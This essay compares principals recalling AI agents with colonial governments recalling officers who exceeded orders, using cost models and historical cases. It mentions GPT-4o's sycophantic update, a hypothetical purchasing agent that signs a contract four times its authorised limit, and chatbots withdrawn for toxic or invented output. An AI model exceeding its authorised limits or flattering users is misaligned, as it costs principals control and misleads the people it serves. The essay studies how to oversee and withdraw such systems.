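# Does the ease of replacing AI agents make their principals more willing to recall them?

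## Recall, disavowal and the comparison with colonial officers

Lawyers and economists call a body that delegates, such as a government or company, the principal, and whoever acts under its authority the agent. In nineteenth-century empires, the agent was often an officer or governor whose letters took months to reach the capital. For a growing number of organisations today, it is an AI system that carries out tasks for them. To recall an agent is to remove it from its post because of what it did or may do. Colonial governments seldom recalled officers who exceeded their orders, and usually did so late, because disowning an officer in public was politically damaging. An AI agent is far easier to replace than an officer was. Does that make its principals more willing to recall it?

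There is a straightforward case that ease of replacement makes principals more willing to recall AI agents. A principal who can install a substitute by tomorrow has less reason to put up with a bad agent than one who cannot easily find a substitute. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, replaced a model faster than any colonial ministry could have replaced an officer. It had released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began restoring the previous version three days after the update had reached everyone, and finished in about 24 hours.

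Easy replacement may make little difference if finding a substitute was never the main obstacle to recall. If embarrassment kept ministers from recalling colonial officers, a substitute who was easier to find would not have helped much. AI agents may also bring new obstacles. In March 2026 the Pentagon was removing Claude, a model made by Anthropic, from its classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosts Claude there, called swapping the models "simple". The magazine expected the rest of the transition to take much longer, because staff had built work around Claude and any successor needed its own security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

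### Principals, agents and the man on the spot

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) starts from the common-law definition of agency, in which one person agrees to let another act for them, subject to the first person's right of control. An AI system is not a legal person, so this legal relation does not automatically apply to it. *AI agent agency* uses "Agent" for the legal role and "agent" for a language model that is joined to tools and can pursue goals and act for a user. The economic theory of delegation depends less on personhood, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on both legal and economic theory to analyse these systems.

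In the economists' account, delegation causes trouble when the agent both knows things the principal does not and wants something different. The political scientist Nicholas Anderson applies this to empires in *A Theory of Inadvertent Expansion*. When the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur Basin for Russia on his own initiative in 1850, officials in Saint Petersburg had to wait at least five months for a reply to a message. Shortly before his own agent conquered Zululand in 1879, the British colonial secretary Michael Hicks Beach told a colleague, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." Preferences also differed, largely because officers and ministers held different positions. An officer saw a threat or an opening across the frontier and wanted to act at once, while ministers had to consider the other great powers and domestic politics.

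Historians call this officer the man on the spot. He acted first and reported afterwards, so the capital learned of a conquest or treaty only after it had happened. The phrase is closely tied to John Galbraith, who wrote *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960). Long (1995), in *The Man on the spot*, took up Galbraith's thesis that events at the edge of the empire led such men to extend British control, often against an official policy of avoiding the expense. Stamford Raffles acquired Singapore in 1819 without authority from London. Commodore George Lambert set off a war with Burma in 1852, and the politician Richard Cobden published a book the next year accusing him of defying the governor-general's instructions. Germany had such men too. *Inadvertent Annexation In East Africa* tells the story of Carl Peters, who sailed out to found a colony in 1884. He recalled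 that the German government did all it could to prevent the colony, but Germany took the territory anyway.

Anderson (2023) reports in *Push and Pull on the Periphery* that nearly a quarter of the important expansions by great powers began without authorisation from the central government. Governments usually kept the gains. He argues that sunk costs, pressure at home and national honour led them to do so when the risk of war or economic isolation was low.

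Slow mail explains only part of this. Officers also wrote most of the reports that officials in the capital used to judge them, and some did not intend to obey the orders that reached them. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who fought France's war in Algeria, declared, "One should burn instructions so as to avoid the temptation of reading them."

### Removing, disowning and undoing

People who talk of "pulling back" an agent tend to conflate three decisions. The first is whether to remove the agent from its post. The second is whether to disavow what it did, which means stating publicly that it acted without the principal's authority or approval. The third is whether to undo the results, for example by handing back territory or cancelling a contract.

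Suppose a furniture importer lets an AI agent reorder timber up to a fixed sum, and the agent signs a contract for four times that amount. The importer could take the agent off purchasing, keep the timber because prices are rising, and say nothing. It could tell its shareholders that nobody had approved the order, but keep the agent at work through the busy season and accept delivery. Or it could pay the supplier to cancel, leave the agent in place, and tell no one else.

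Colonial governments used this freedom. In 1825 London recalled Lord Charles Somerset, governor of the Cape Colony, without openly disavowing him. It called the recall a "leave of absence", and he never went back, although his term did not formally end until 1829. Ten years after the recall, the colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, focused on the results of his agents' actions and gave up the Transkei region of South Africa after they had claimed it.

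The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a principal can publicly reject a supplier well before it stops using the supplier's AI. Anthropic had refused to drop its two limits on using Claude, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, posted a statement that accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" but kept its services for up to six months. The text appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude that same day. Hegseth's statement was not strictly a disavowal, because he was attacking the supplier's terms and not anything the model had done. The case does count as a recall on the Pentagon's own reasoning, because officials argued that Anthropic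 might disable or alter the model during a military operation.

A ready substitute makes it easier to remove an agent, but it doesn't get the importer out of its timber contract. It helps with disavowal only if the principal can make the change without anyone asking why. An officer's absence was hard to hide, but a company can probably replace one version of a model with another without attracting as much attention. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update, which it had expected to be subtle.

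### Ways of withdrawing an AI agent

Principals of an AI agent have more choices than a ministry deciding whether to send for an officer.

- A patch is a filter, instruction or small update that the principal applies while the agent keeps working.
- A rollback returns users to an earlier version of the model.
- Retraining changes the model's behaviour by further training, after which it stays in its post or returns to it.
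- A swap puts a different model, often another company's, in the same post.
- A full shutdown takes the model out of service altogether, with no other version standing in.

OpenAI used two of these in sequence. Late on the Sunday after the update, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, and on the Monday it started the rollback. In the retraining procedure OpenAI describes, developers train the model on examples of ideal answers, then have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

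A patch leaves the agent in post, so it is an alternative to recall. Retraining is a borderline case, similar to summoning an officer home for instruction and sending him out again. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines recall differently, as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, whatever the motive. It uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, for keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

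Companies have fully shut down AI systems, mostly soon after release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft pulled after 16 hours for toxic output, and Galactica, which Meta pulled after three days because it made things up. They doubt that these are good precedents, because neither system had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate more once a model is built into many applications.

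### The developer and the customer

A principal's options depend on whether it controls the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Whoever controls the weights can run, copy, retrain or delete the model. A customer who reaches the model over the internet can only stop using it or ask the developer for something else. The AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and an organisation that uses the system under its own authority the "deployer". This division is a simplification, since *AI Agents are not ready* counts trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users among the parties who shape what an agent does.

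A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can withdraw it from every customer at once, including those who would rather keep it. It largely loses this power once it publishes the weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude openly released models from their proposals, calling restrictions on such models largely unenforceable.

Claude's place on the Pentagon's networks lies between these arrangements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic, once it has supplied a model for those systems, cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Nor can the company see what staff type into it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model that replaces the old one completely, and the cloud providers and the department then test the newcomer before approving it. So the developer keeps the ability to retrain, but only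 the customer can remove the agent from its post. (In August 2026 the court held the government's measures against Anthropic unlawful. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the company's challenge to a designation under a separate statute in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.)

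Colonial authority also had several layers, but they formed a chain of command. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general whose instructions Lambert allegedly defied, answered to London. Neither a developer nor its customer commands the other, and one may want to recall an agent that the other wants to keep.

### The costs of recall

It helps to split what a principal pays for recall into four parts.

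- R, the replacement cost, is the cost of obtaining and installing a substitute. An empire had a vast number of posts to fill and few eligible candidates for the remote ones. A developer may have last month's version ready to run.
- D, the disavowal cost, is the political, legal and reputational cost of admitting that the agent had to go. Anderson describes ministers who feared looking weak and out of control in front of opponents, the public and other states.
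- I, the integration cost, is the cost of rebuilding, recertifying and relearning whatever grew up around the agent, including the work lost in the meantime. Some of it is easy to miss. Kahn's concern about the Pentagon was that staff had learned where Claude tends to go wrong, and would go on checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones.
- C, the competitive cost, is the ground lost to rivals who do not pull back. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company which withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind less careful competitors.

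These costs set the recall threshold, which is how likely harm must seem before recall is worthwhile. Easy replacement lowers R, the replacement cost. If R was most of the total, the threshold should drop a long way, and principals should act on much weaker evidence than a colonial secretary would have wanted. If R was a small part, the threshold will barely move. It could even rise if organisations also build more on top of agents because they are easy to install.

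Who bears the burden also depends on who recalls the agent. A developer that rolls back a model bears most of D and C, but much of I falls on customers who had no say in the decision. A customer that switches suppliers pays for its own rebuilding, but can more easily blame someone else for the fault.

### Where the comparison is weakest

A colonial officer was one person, with a career to advance and friends at home. Colonial agents on the frontier ran press campaigns and lobbied members of the government. When Cecil Rhodes set out in 1890 to take what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that the British government would feel obliged to step in if they got into trouble. A model has no such patrons. Any defence it gets comes from the people who use or sell it, for reasons that belong under I and C more than under personal loyalty.

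The larger difference is that a model runs as many copies at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the company conceded that a single default personality could not suit all of them. Withdrawing a model empties every post it fills, whereas recalling a governor emptied only one. A single customer can still withdraw its own copies and leave the rest running.

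This could favour either earlier or later recall. If a flaw does the same harm in each of a thousand posts, and withdrawal causes the same disruption in each, both sides of the calculation grow a thousandfold and the threshold stays the same. But one public admission covers all the copies, so D need not grow in proportion, which favours earlier recall. On the other hand, a thousand posts falling vacant on the same day may well do more damage than a thousand separate vacancies, because no experienced neighbour can take over the work.

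Distance matters less for AI agents than it did for colonial officers, because a developer or customer can often record an agent's actions as they happen. The agent therefore lacks much of the officer's monopoly on information. Someone still has to notice the important entry, and O'Brien and colleagues list data overload among the obstacles to monitoring. Automated systems can also fail quickly, so an agent may present its principal with a fait accompli in minutes, whereas Nevelskoi needed a season.

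*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* suggests that because AIs are easy to copy and run, competition among them may be stronger than among human workers, which would give each agent less leverage over its principal. That seems right for rival models. But a colonial officer's replacement at least had his own temperament, while two copies of the same model share the same flaw, so exchanging one for the other leaves the flaw in place. The principal needs a different version or a different model.

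## Why governments seldom recalled officers who exceeded their orders

A shortage of replacements was probably one of the weaker reasons colonial governments kept officers who disobeyed them. By the time ministers learned what an officer had done, he had often won something they did not want to give back, and he might have admirers at home. Removing him also meant admitting that he had acted outside their control, sometimes while the opposition was accusing them of that.

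### How a conquest became policy

Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* divides these episodes into two steps. First, an officer, official, trader or explorer takes territory without orders from the capital. Leaders in the capital then decide whether to accept it. Distance and poor information largely explain why the officer could act, but not why leaders accepted the territory afterwards.

Anderson thinks leaders could not reliably control officers by choosing more obedient men, watching them more closely, or punishing disobedience. Empires had too many posts to vet everyone properly, and letters travelled too slowly for close supervision. Punishment was awkward because elites and the public tended to rally behind the officer. Officers could expect this support, which encouraged them to take risks that their governments would have to answer for.

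Once an officer has taken a province, the government only has to pay to govern it. Suppose a province is worth 6 to a government and would cost 5 to conquer and 3 to govern. No sensible minister would order the conquest, because the total cost is 8. But once an officer has spent the 5 without asking, ministers can either pay 3 for something worth 6 or give it up and get nothing. The sunk cost of the conquest therefore puts pressure on them to keep the province. Anderson adds that leaders disliked the thought of having wasted the money and lives already spent.

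Domestic politics usually discouraged recall too. Ministers who opposed an acquisition often kept quiet for fear of seeming to side with the enemy. The pressure could be much worse than bad press. Japan's Kwantung Army invaded Manchuria without orders in 1931, and the invasion contributed to the fall of one prime minister and the later assassination of another, as Anderson recounts.

Leaders also worried about national honour. Even when they did not think a new territory brought prestige, they feared that handing it back would make them look weak, especially in regions where they relied on a reputation for firmness. When Tsar Nicholas I heard about the unauthorised annexation of the Amur, he declared that where the Russian flag had once gone up it must never come down. Publicly rejecting a territory could also take months and draw attention to the government's loss of control. Anderson argues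 that leaders often preferred to accept the territory quickly and hide that nobody had ordered its capture.

Most of these pressures concern the territory more than the officer. The sum above is the same whether the officer who took the province stays to govern it or goes home. A government could therefore keep the land and remove the officer, as Russia eventually did after the capture of Tashkent. The officer's main protection was his popularity, along with the awkwardness of punishing him for taking land that the government had decided to keep.

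Leaders did sometimes reject what their officers had done. Anderson finds that the most important reason was geopolitical risk, meaning the danger of economic isolation, war with a regional power, or a serious clash with another great power. Governments have run such risks for territory many times. But they are less willing to fight when an officer surprises them, because they have had no chance to choose the time and place or prepare for the consequences, as they can when they plan a conquest themselves.

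Anderson collected 258 territorial expansions by great powers between 1816 and 2014, and could classify 251 of them as ordered or unauthorised. He counted 55 of those 251, or 22 per cent, as unauthorised. He put an expansion in that group only if one primary source, or at least two secondary sources, indicated that no leader in the capital had approved it in advance.

Expansions were much less likely to be unauthorised where the territory already had a telegraph station (8 per cent, against 38 per cent where it had none). They were also less likely to be unauthorised when they were risky (9 per cent, against 32 per cent of the others). After Anderson allows for the date, the distance from the capital and several other factors, a telegraph station is associated with a drop of about 23 percentage points in the likelihood that an expansion was unauthorised, and high risk with a drop of about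 14.

The figures on risk are weaker evidence than those on the telegraph. They lose statistical significance when Anderson controls for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorised cases took place. They also compare unauthorised expansions with ordered ones, whereas the theory is about why leaders accepted some unauthorised claims and refused others. Anderson relies on pairs of case studies for that comparison. Germany, for instance, kept Carl Peters's claims in East Africa in 1885 but refused his further claims in 1890 because it feared a conflict with Britain.

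### What the counts leave out

In all 55 of these cases, the government kept the territory. Anderson left out failed expansions because they are hard to find. When an officer claimed some land and his government quietly told him to give it back, the episode was often too minor to appear in histories or even in published collections of government papers.

So nobody can tell from the 55 how often leaders refused. If they refused only ten other claims in the same period, they accepted about 85 per cent, but if they refused 110, they accepted a third. Anderson acknowledges this and says readers should interpret his results in light of it. He adds that embarrassed leaders had reasons to hide or destroy the records of conquests they accepted, so the count of 55 is probably too low as well.

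The dataset also can't show whether officers were recalled, because its variables describe the territory, the great power and the circumstances, but not what happened to the officer. If a government kept a province and dismissed the officer who took it, the case would look the same in the data as one in which he got a medal.

Quiet recalls are also the most likely to go unnoticed. Lord Charles Somerset's "leave of absence" from the Cape is well known because he was a prominent governor, but a captain recalled the same way from a small fort would look like any other officer going home. The claim that governments seldom recalled officers who exceeded their orders is therefore reasonably safe for those who won large territories and became famous, but much less safe for the rest. The famous cases probably also make recall look more politically painful than it normally was, since people had little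 reason to write about the painless ones.

### What happened to the officers

In late 1842 Major General Charles Napier of the East India Company decided to seize Sind, now part of Pakistan, and by March 1843 he had. The company's directors condemned the conquest and called for the return of the territory. According to Anderson, the prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the conquest "unconscionable folly", but he and his cabinet were much more careful in public. William Gladstone, then a cabinet member, later recalled that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it". In 1844 the directors recalled the governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, who had defended the conquest in a letter to Queen Victoria, but Britain kept Sind.

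A quarter of a century earlier, Andrew Jackson had put the United States government in a similar position. In 1818 Jackson, who later became president, was a major general pursuing the Seminoles into Spanish Florida. He had seen orders forbidding his predecessor to attack Spanish forts, but he took two of them and the city of Pensacola, and executed two British subjects. President Monroe's cabinet held six long meetings about it that July, and Anderson reports that most members at first opposed what Jackson had done. But he was a national celebrity with powerful supporters, and the conquest had shown that Spain could not defend the province. Spain's minister in Washington said that his government would give up the Floridas "for nothing". The United States withdrew from part of the territory, pressed Spain for the rest, and obtained all of it by treaty in February 1819.

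Mikhail Cherniaev lost his post, but not immediately. He took the Central Asian city of Chimkent in September 1864, before receiving any order to do so, and then made a failed attack on Tashkent in which 16 Russians died. The war minister, Dmitry Miliutin, told him to do nothing further without specific orders. Cherniaev took Tashkent anyway in June 1865. The foreign minister and Miliutin at first agreed that he should eventually withdraw, but Tsar Alexander II called the conquest "glorious" and ordered rewards.

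Cherniaev went on disobeying orders and also mismanaged the occupation's finances. The tsar ordered his recall in November 1865, but Cherniaev did not reach Saint Petersburg until the end of April 1866, partly, Anderson suggests, because so popular an officer was hard to remove. The government did not really disavow him. The tsar embraced him when he arrived, and in accounts written soon afterwards the War Ministry largely cleared him and blamed the neighbouring state of Bukhara. In August Russia formally annexed Tashkent, which he had captured.

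In French Indochina the outcome was the reverse. Admiral Dupré, the governor of Cochinchina, told Paris in July 1873 that he was ready to occupy Hanoi, even at the risk of "disavowal, recall, or the loss of rank". Paris refused to allow a conquest. Dupré sent a young naval officer, Francis Garnier, with written instructions not to intervene, and may have given him different ones in private. Garnier stormed the Hanoi citadel on 20 November and took most of the surrounding region of Tonkin within a month. On 21 December a force known as the Black Flags ambushed and killed him.

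The French cabinet promptly ordered a withdrawal and handed the conquests back. France had recently lost a war to Prussia, and Anderson quotes ministers who were afraid of how Germany and Britain would react. The decision was also politically easy at home, because few people in France wanted Tonkin and Garnier, the officer most to blame, was dead. Dupré, who had sent him there, now wrote to Paris about his "imprudence".

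The officer's death can't be the whole explanation. Henri Rivière also died in Tonkin after seizing territory there without authority in 1882–83, but this time France kept it. French leaders now felt that national honour was at stake and expected little trouble from abroad, but a war with China followed.

Joseph Galliéni's annexation in Senegal, which he made on his own initiative, failed in 1881 because French leaders found the terms of his treaty unacceptable, according to Anderson. A bad treaty is probably easier to abandon than a conquest, since it takes fewer lives and less money to obtain.

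### Bartle Frere and the Zulu War

Ministers rarely had to explain in public why they kept an officer who had disobeyed them. They had to do so for Sir Bartle Frere, Britain's High Commissioner in southern Africa, and their reasons are in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

In the autumn of 1878 the government told Frere to treat the Zulu kingdom with forbearance, and later sent him troops on the understanding that he would use them for defence. In December, without clearing it with London, Frere sent the Zulu king, Cetewayo, an ultimatum that required him, among other things, to disband his army. Ministers had the full terms by 2 January 1879, and about ten days later British troops invaded. On 23 January the colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, wrote that he did not wish to question Frere's policy. But after news arrived of a disastrous British defeat, he sent Frere a dispatch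 on 19 March saying that he found no "urgent necessity" that could justify acting without the government's approval when war was so likely to result.

The government published this censure and left Frere in his post. In the House of Lords on 25 March, Lord Lansdowne moved a resolution regretting both the ultimatum and the decision to keep him. He argued that ministers should either have trusted Frere or recalled him. The Duke of Somerset said more bluntly, "If they changed their policy, they must change their man."

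The prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield (Benjamin Disraeli), gave several reasons for not recalling Frere. He said that great services should not count for nothing because of one error, and that making Frere a scapegoat would have been easy and would have drawn some of the public's anger away from ministers. He also told the House that the cabinet had considered whether anyone equally qualified could take over, and had concluded that Frere was probably better than any alternative. Lord Granville, for the opposition, thought the government had created its own problem. He said that Frere might well resign after such a public censure, and that ministers would then be dismounting in midstream "without any other horse being at hand".

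This is direct evidence that replacement cost mattered. A prime minister said in public that he had looked at the alternatives and found them wanting, and one of his critics agreed that no successor was ready. But Beaconsfield was defending his government against a motion of censure, so he had every reason to present the decision as a judgement about personnel. His claim that a recall would have been popular also needs some discounting. It might have pleased the public, but it would have meant giving way to his opponents on the very point they had chosen for their attack. Hansard has the same motion coming before the Commons two days later. (Owners of AI systems also face demands for withdrawal from outside, from courts and regulators among others.)

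Within about two months, by the end of May, ministers had given Sir Garnet Wolseley command of the troops and control of all dealings with Cetewayo. The Spectator, a weekly magazine critical of Frere, saw no reason why the cabinet had not done this three months earlier, since nothing important had changed. Wolseley was already well known. During the March debate, Lansdowne had cited Wolseley's earlier estimate of how many troops the colony needed for its defence.

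Ministers took care not to call this a dismissal. Hansard records that Hicks Beach rejected the suggestion in the Commons that the government had abandoned Frere and dismissed him in disgrace. The Spectator called his dispatch to Frere "almost apologetic". The dispatch praised Frere's zeal and energy and explained that his presence at the seat of war had become impossible. Frere also had many friends in the colonies. *Bartle Frere and Principles of British Government* describes a public holiday and a dinner in his honour at Pretoria, and a resolution congratulating the Queen on having such a faithful servant.

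Frere stayed on at Cape Town because the government still wanted him for Confederation, a plan to join the South African colonies into one federation. He had gone out chiefly to bring this about. Gladstone's Liberals, who took office in 1880, kept him until the plan had failed, even though disavowing him should have been politically easy. They had not appointed him, and their leaders had demanded his recall while in opposition. The Spectator reported his recall on 7 August, along with the official explanation that he and the government had never been in harmony and that the special reason for sending him no longer existed.

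The magazine accepted the case for delaying Frere's recall, and at the time had urged his critics to trust the government until the question of Confederation was settled. If the Liberals had removed Frere at once, it argued, his supporters could have blamed them for wrecking Confederation by withdrawing the one man who might have achieved it. Ministers also could not say openly that they meant to recall him later, because that would have destroyed whatever influence he had left. Now that he had tried and failed, the magazine held, nobody could call his treatment unfair. Waiting protected a project that the government had built around Frere and made him easier to disown.

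Nearly twenty months passed between the ultimatum and the recall. The full terms took about three weeks to reach London, so slow mail explains very little of the delay. The search for a substitute might explain the two months before Wolseley's appointment, if Beaconsfield's account is right. The search can hardly explain the next fourteen months, when two successive governments kept Frere at Cape Town for the sake of Confederation. Of the four costs of recall, integration cost seems to explain most of this last period, and disavowal cost some of it.

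### Was a substitute hard to find?

There is a reasonable case that governments sometimes kept these officers because they were hard to replace. Anderson points out that remote posts had few eligible candidates. A replacement also had to reach the post, and in the 1860s the journey from Orenburg, the Russian base at the southern end of the Urals, to the front in Central Asia took a month. Arriving could be dangerous too. In 1899 men of the Voulet–Chanoine expedition in West Africa killed the officer France had sent to take it over.

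Replacing an officer could be difficult, but that doesn't seem to have decided the best-known cases. Russia had no trouble finding another general for Central Asia, and Britain found Wolseley. Peel's difficulty over Sind was that British soldiers had already died for it, so a ready substitute would not have helped him much. The cabinet in Washington was arguing about Jackson's popularity and what it could get from Spain, and another available general would have settled neither question.

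Slow communications were a separate obstacle from the difficulty of replacing officers, because they let an officer finish before anyone could stop him. When Miliutin heard in 1864 of Cherniaev's first attack on Chimkent, he complained that "communications are so slow that any instructions arrive too late". A recall that arrived after a city had fallen could only prevent later conquests. The telegraph helped by letting ministers intervene earlier, however scarce good generals remained. Still, ten of the 55 unauthorised expansions in Anderson's data happened where a telegraph station already existed.

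Recall may also have been less useful than it looked, because the replacement often behaved the same way. Cherniaev was back in Saint Petersburg by the end of April 1866. Anderson's list includes another unauthorised Russian conquest in the region, at Khujand, in May. The following year the tsar chose Konstantin von Kaufman to govern the new territory. Kaufman was unusually well vetted. He had been Miliutin's personal aide, and he assured the tsar that he did not fear supervision. In June 1868 he conquered Bukhara without authorisation, and he refused when the government ordered him to return it. In 1871 he sent troops to take the Ili valley from China, against a direct order. Russia gave most of the valley back in 1881, when keeping it risked a war.

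This fits Anderson's view that officers and ministers disagreed mainly because they saw the frontier from different posts. Jackson, for example, seized Florida as a general and offered to take Cuba next, but as president in 1836–37 he passed up the chance to annex Texas because it would probably have meant war with Mexico. If the post shapes an officer's conduct this much, a government gains less by replacing him and will tolerate more before it does.

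Governments probably seldom recalled these officers partly because they liked the results, and not only because of the drawbacks of recall. Washington had wanted Florida for years. Saint Petersburg had its own plans to expand in Central Asia, and some historians think accounts of officers out of control there are exaggerated. Anderson himself accepts that Chimkent was already on the government's longer-term list, so Cherniaev mostly disobeyed about the timing. But approval of the results does not explain Sind well, since Peel was furious in private. It also does not explain the case of Frere, whom ministers kept even though they condemned what he had done.

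Leaders who did object held back mostly for political reasons. They did not want to punish a popular man, concede a point to the opposition, or admit that they had lost control. Frere's superiors also had a project, Confederation, that seemed to depend on him. If Beaconsfield had had an equally able High Commissioner waiting in Cape Town in March 1879, he would have lost one of his arguments for keeping Frere and might have moved him aside two months sooner. But he would still have faced Lansdowne's motion and wanted Confederation. In Russia, a general standing by in Orenburg might have replaced Cherniaev before the winter, but Tashkent would already have fallen.

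Easier replacement would probably have made more difference lower in the hierarchy. A government could disown an obscure officer with little political trouble if he had no conquests to his name and no friends in the newspapers. The difficulty of finding and sending a replacement may well have been the main reason he kept his post. Historians know least about these men, for the reasons Anderson gives. Many AI agents do work closer to theirs than to Frere's. The furniture importer's purchasing agent, for example, has no public supporters who would object if it were recalled for ordering too much timber.

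## How replacement cost enters the decision to dismiss

A principal gains from recalling an agent when the harm it can expect to avoid is larger than the cost of the recall. Let L be the size of the harm, p the probability that it happens if the agent stays, and q the probability that it happens anyway under the substitute. Recall is then worthwhile when

(p − q)L > R + D + I + C

The right-hand side adds up the costs of replacement, disavowal, integration and competition. Dividing by L gives the recall threshold, q + (R + D + I + C)/L, which p has to exceed. Harm the agent has already done, such as signing a bad contract, isn't included in the sum and matters only as evidence of what the agent might do in the future.

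### A worked example

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to advise customers on their mortgages and begins to suspect the advice is bad. The figures in the table are invented, and L is 100 throughout.

| Situation | R | D | I | C | q | Recall if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 35 | 5 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Substitute almost free | 0.1 | 35 | 5 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Disavowal also cheaper | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
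| Substitute shares the fault | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

Making the substitute almost free lowers the threshold by only three percentage points, because R was 3 of the original 50. The bank would gain much more from a way to withdraw the agent without a scandal. In the last row, the substitute is quite likely to give the same bad advice, perhaps because its training was similar. The bank should then keep an agent that it thinks has a 70 per cent chance of causing the harm. If the substitute were exactly as risky as the agent, no recall that cost anything would be worthwhile.

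These results depend on D being the largest cost. If the substitute cost 35 and the disavowal only 3, the threshold would start at the same 0.60, but making the substitute almost free would lower it to about 0.25. Obscure officers and AI agents that do routine work may be closer to this case.

Replacement cost can also affect q. A principal with plenty of substitutes can try several, keep the best, and replace it if it disappoints, whereas a ministry with one eligible captain had to accept whatever risks he brought. So easy replacement could help more than the second row of the table suggests, provided the substitutes really differ from one another.

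D is harder to estimate than it looks in the table. If the bank keeps the agent and the bad advice comes to light, it will probably have to disown the agent anyway, and in worse circumstances. D should therefore include only the extra cost of disowning the agent now. Executives may not see it that way, because they would be accepting certain embarrassment today to avoid embarrassment that may never come.

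### The value of waiting

So far we have assumed that the bank must either recall the agent now or keep it for good. In practice it can also wait and find out more. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) studied a similar choice for companies considering investments they could not reverse. He argued that a company should invest only when waiting would cost more than the value of the information it expects to gain.

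Suppose, again with invented figures, that a week's audit would settle whether the bank's agent is faulty. A faulty agent does 5 of harm during that week and 100 over the year, a sound agent does none, and a permanent recall costs 20. If the bank had to make a final decision now, without the audit, it should recall the agent whenever p, the probability that the agent is faulty, is above 0.2. But waiting for the audit costs only 25p on average, because the bank suffers the week's harm and pays for a recall only if the agent is faulty. Recalling the agent today costs 20 whether or not it is faulty. The bank should therefore wait for the audit unless p is above 0.8.

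Now suppose the bank can suspend the agent during the audit and put it back if the audit clears it, at a cost of 0.5. Suspending costs 0.5 + 20p on average, which is less than the cost of waiting when p is above 0.1. Because recall is now cheap and reversible, the bank should act on a much weaker suspicion.

This works only if suspending the agent does little harm of any kind. Putting the agent back restores the service, but it doesn't take back an announcement that the bank had doubts about its own advice, and it may embarrass the bank a second time. A rollback that is easy to reverse technically can therefore be hard to reverse politically. The case for waiting is also weaker when the harm the agent might do is permanent. For example, the bank couldn't undo a leak of customers' records after the audit.

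An audit is unlikely to settle everything in a week. The economist Avinash Dixit studied decisions in which the uncertainty never ends, starting in 1989 with companies deciding whether to enter or leave a market. In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), he observed that companies stay in business for long periods while losing money. This may be sensible, because conditions could improve and leaving would mean paying to come back. In *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (1991), he showed that when reversing a decision is costly, doing nothing is best across a range of conditions, and that this matters even when the cost is small.

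For example, suppose the furniture importer from earlier can choose between two purchasing agents whose relative performance drifts randomly. If it switches as soon as the other agent pulls slightly ahead, it may have to pay to switch back a week later. So it should wait until the lead is large enough that it will probably last. If the change in the lead over a month has a standard deviation of σ, and each switch costs k, the importer should switch when the other agent is ahead by about (3σ²k/2)^(1/3) a month, as long as k is small.

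The cube root is the important part of this formula, and a rough argument explains it. Random drift takes about h²/σ² months to wipe out a lead of h. Over that time, the better agent earns about h × h²/σ², or h³/σ², more than the worse one. Switching is worthwhile once that gain exceeds the cost of switching, so the lead the importer should wait for grows with the cube root of the cost.

With σ at 4 and a switching cost of 3, the importer should wait for a lead of about 4.2 a month before switching. If the cost falls to 0.1, it should still wait for a lead of about 1.3. Cutting the cost thirtyfold only shrinks the range of inaction to about a third. At the lower cost, the importer keeps the worse agent even when a switch would pay for itself in about two days, because the lead could easily disappear.

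*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the idea to a broad class of random processes. The range of inaction still tends to widen as the costs rise, but the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty.

Cheap replacement should therefore make principals quicker to change agents, but by less than the fall in price suggests. If the importer also incurred D, I and C at every switch, cutting R from 3 to 0.1 in a total of 50 would narrow the range by only about 2 per cent.

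All this makes delay hard to interpret. A principal that keeps an agent it doubts may be embarrassed to remove it or may be sensibly waiting to learn more, and an outsider usually can't tell which. The Liberals who left Frere at Cape Town arguably had both reasons.

### Why boards seldom fire chief executives

Company boards offer a way to separate these explanations because they face the decision often and leave good records. Lucian Taylor, a finance professor at the Wharton School, studied departures of chief executives from large American companies between 1970 and 2006, using news reports to identify who had been forced out. Boards fired about 2 per cent of chief executives a year. Taylor then modelled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and can pay to hire a replacement of unknown ability. He asked how expensive a firing would have to seem to boards to explain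 why they do it so rarely.

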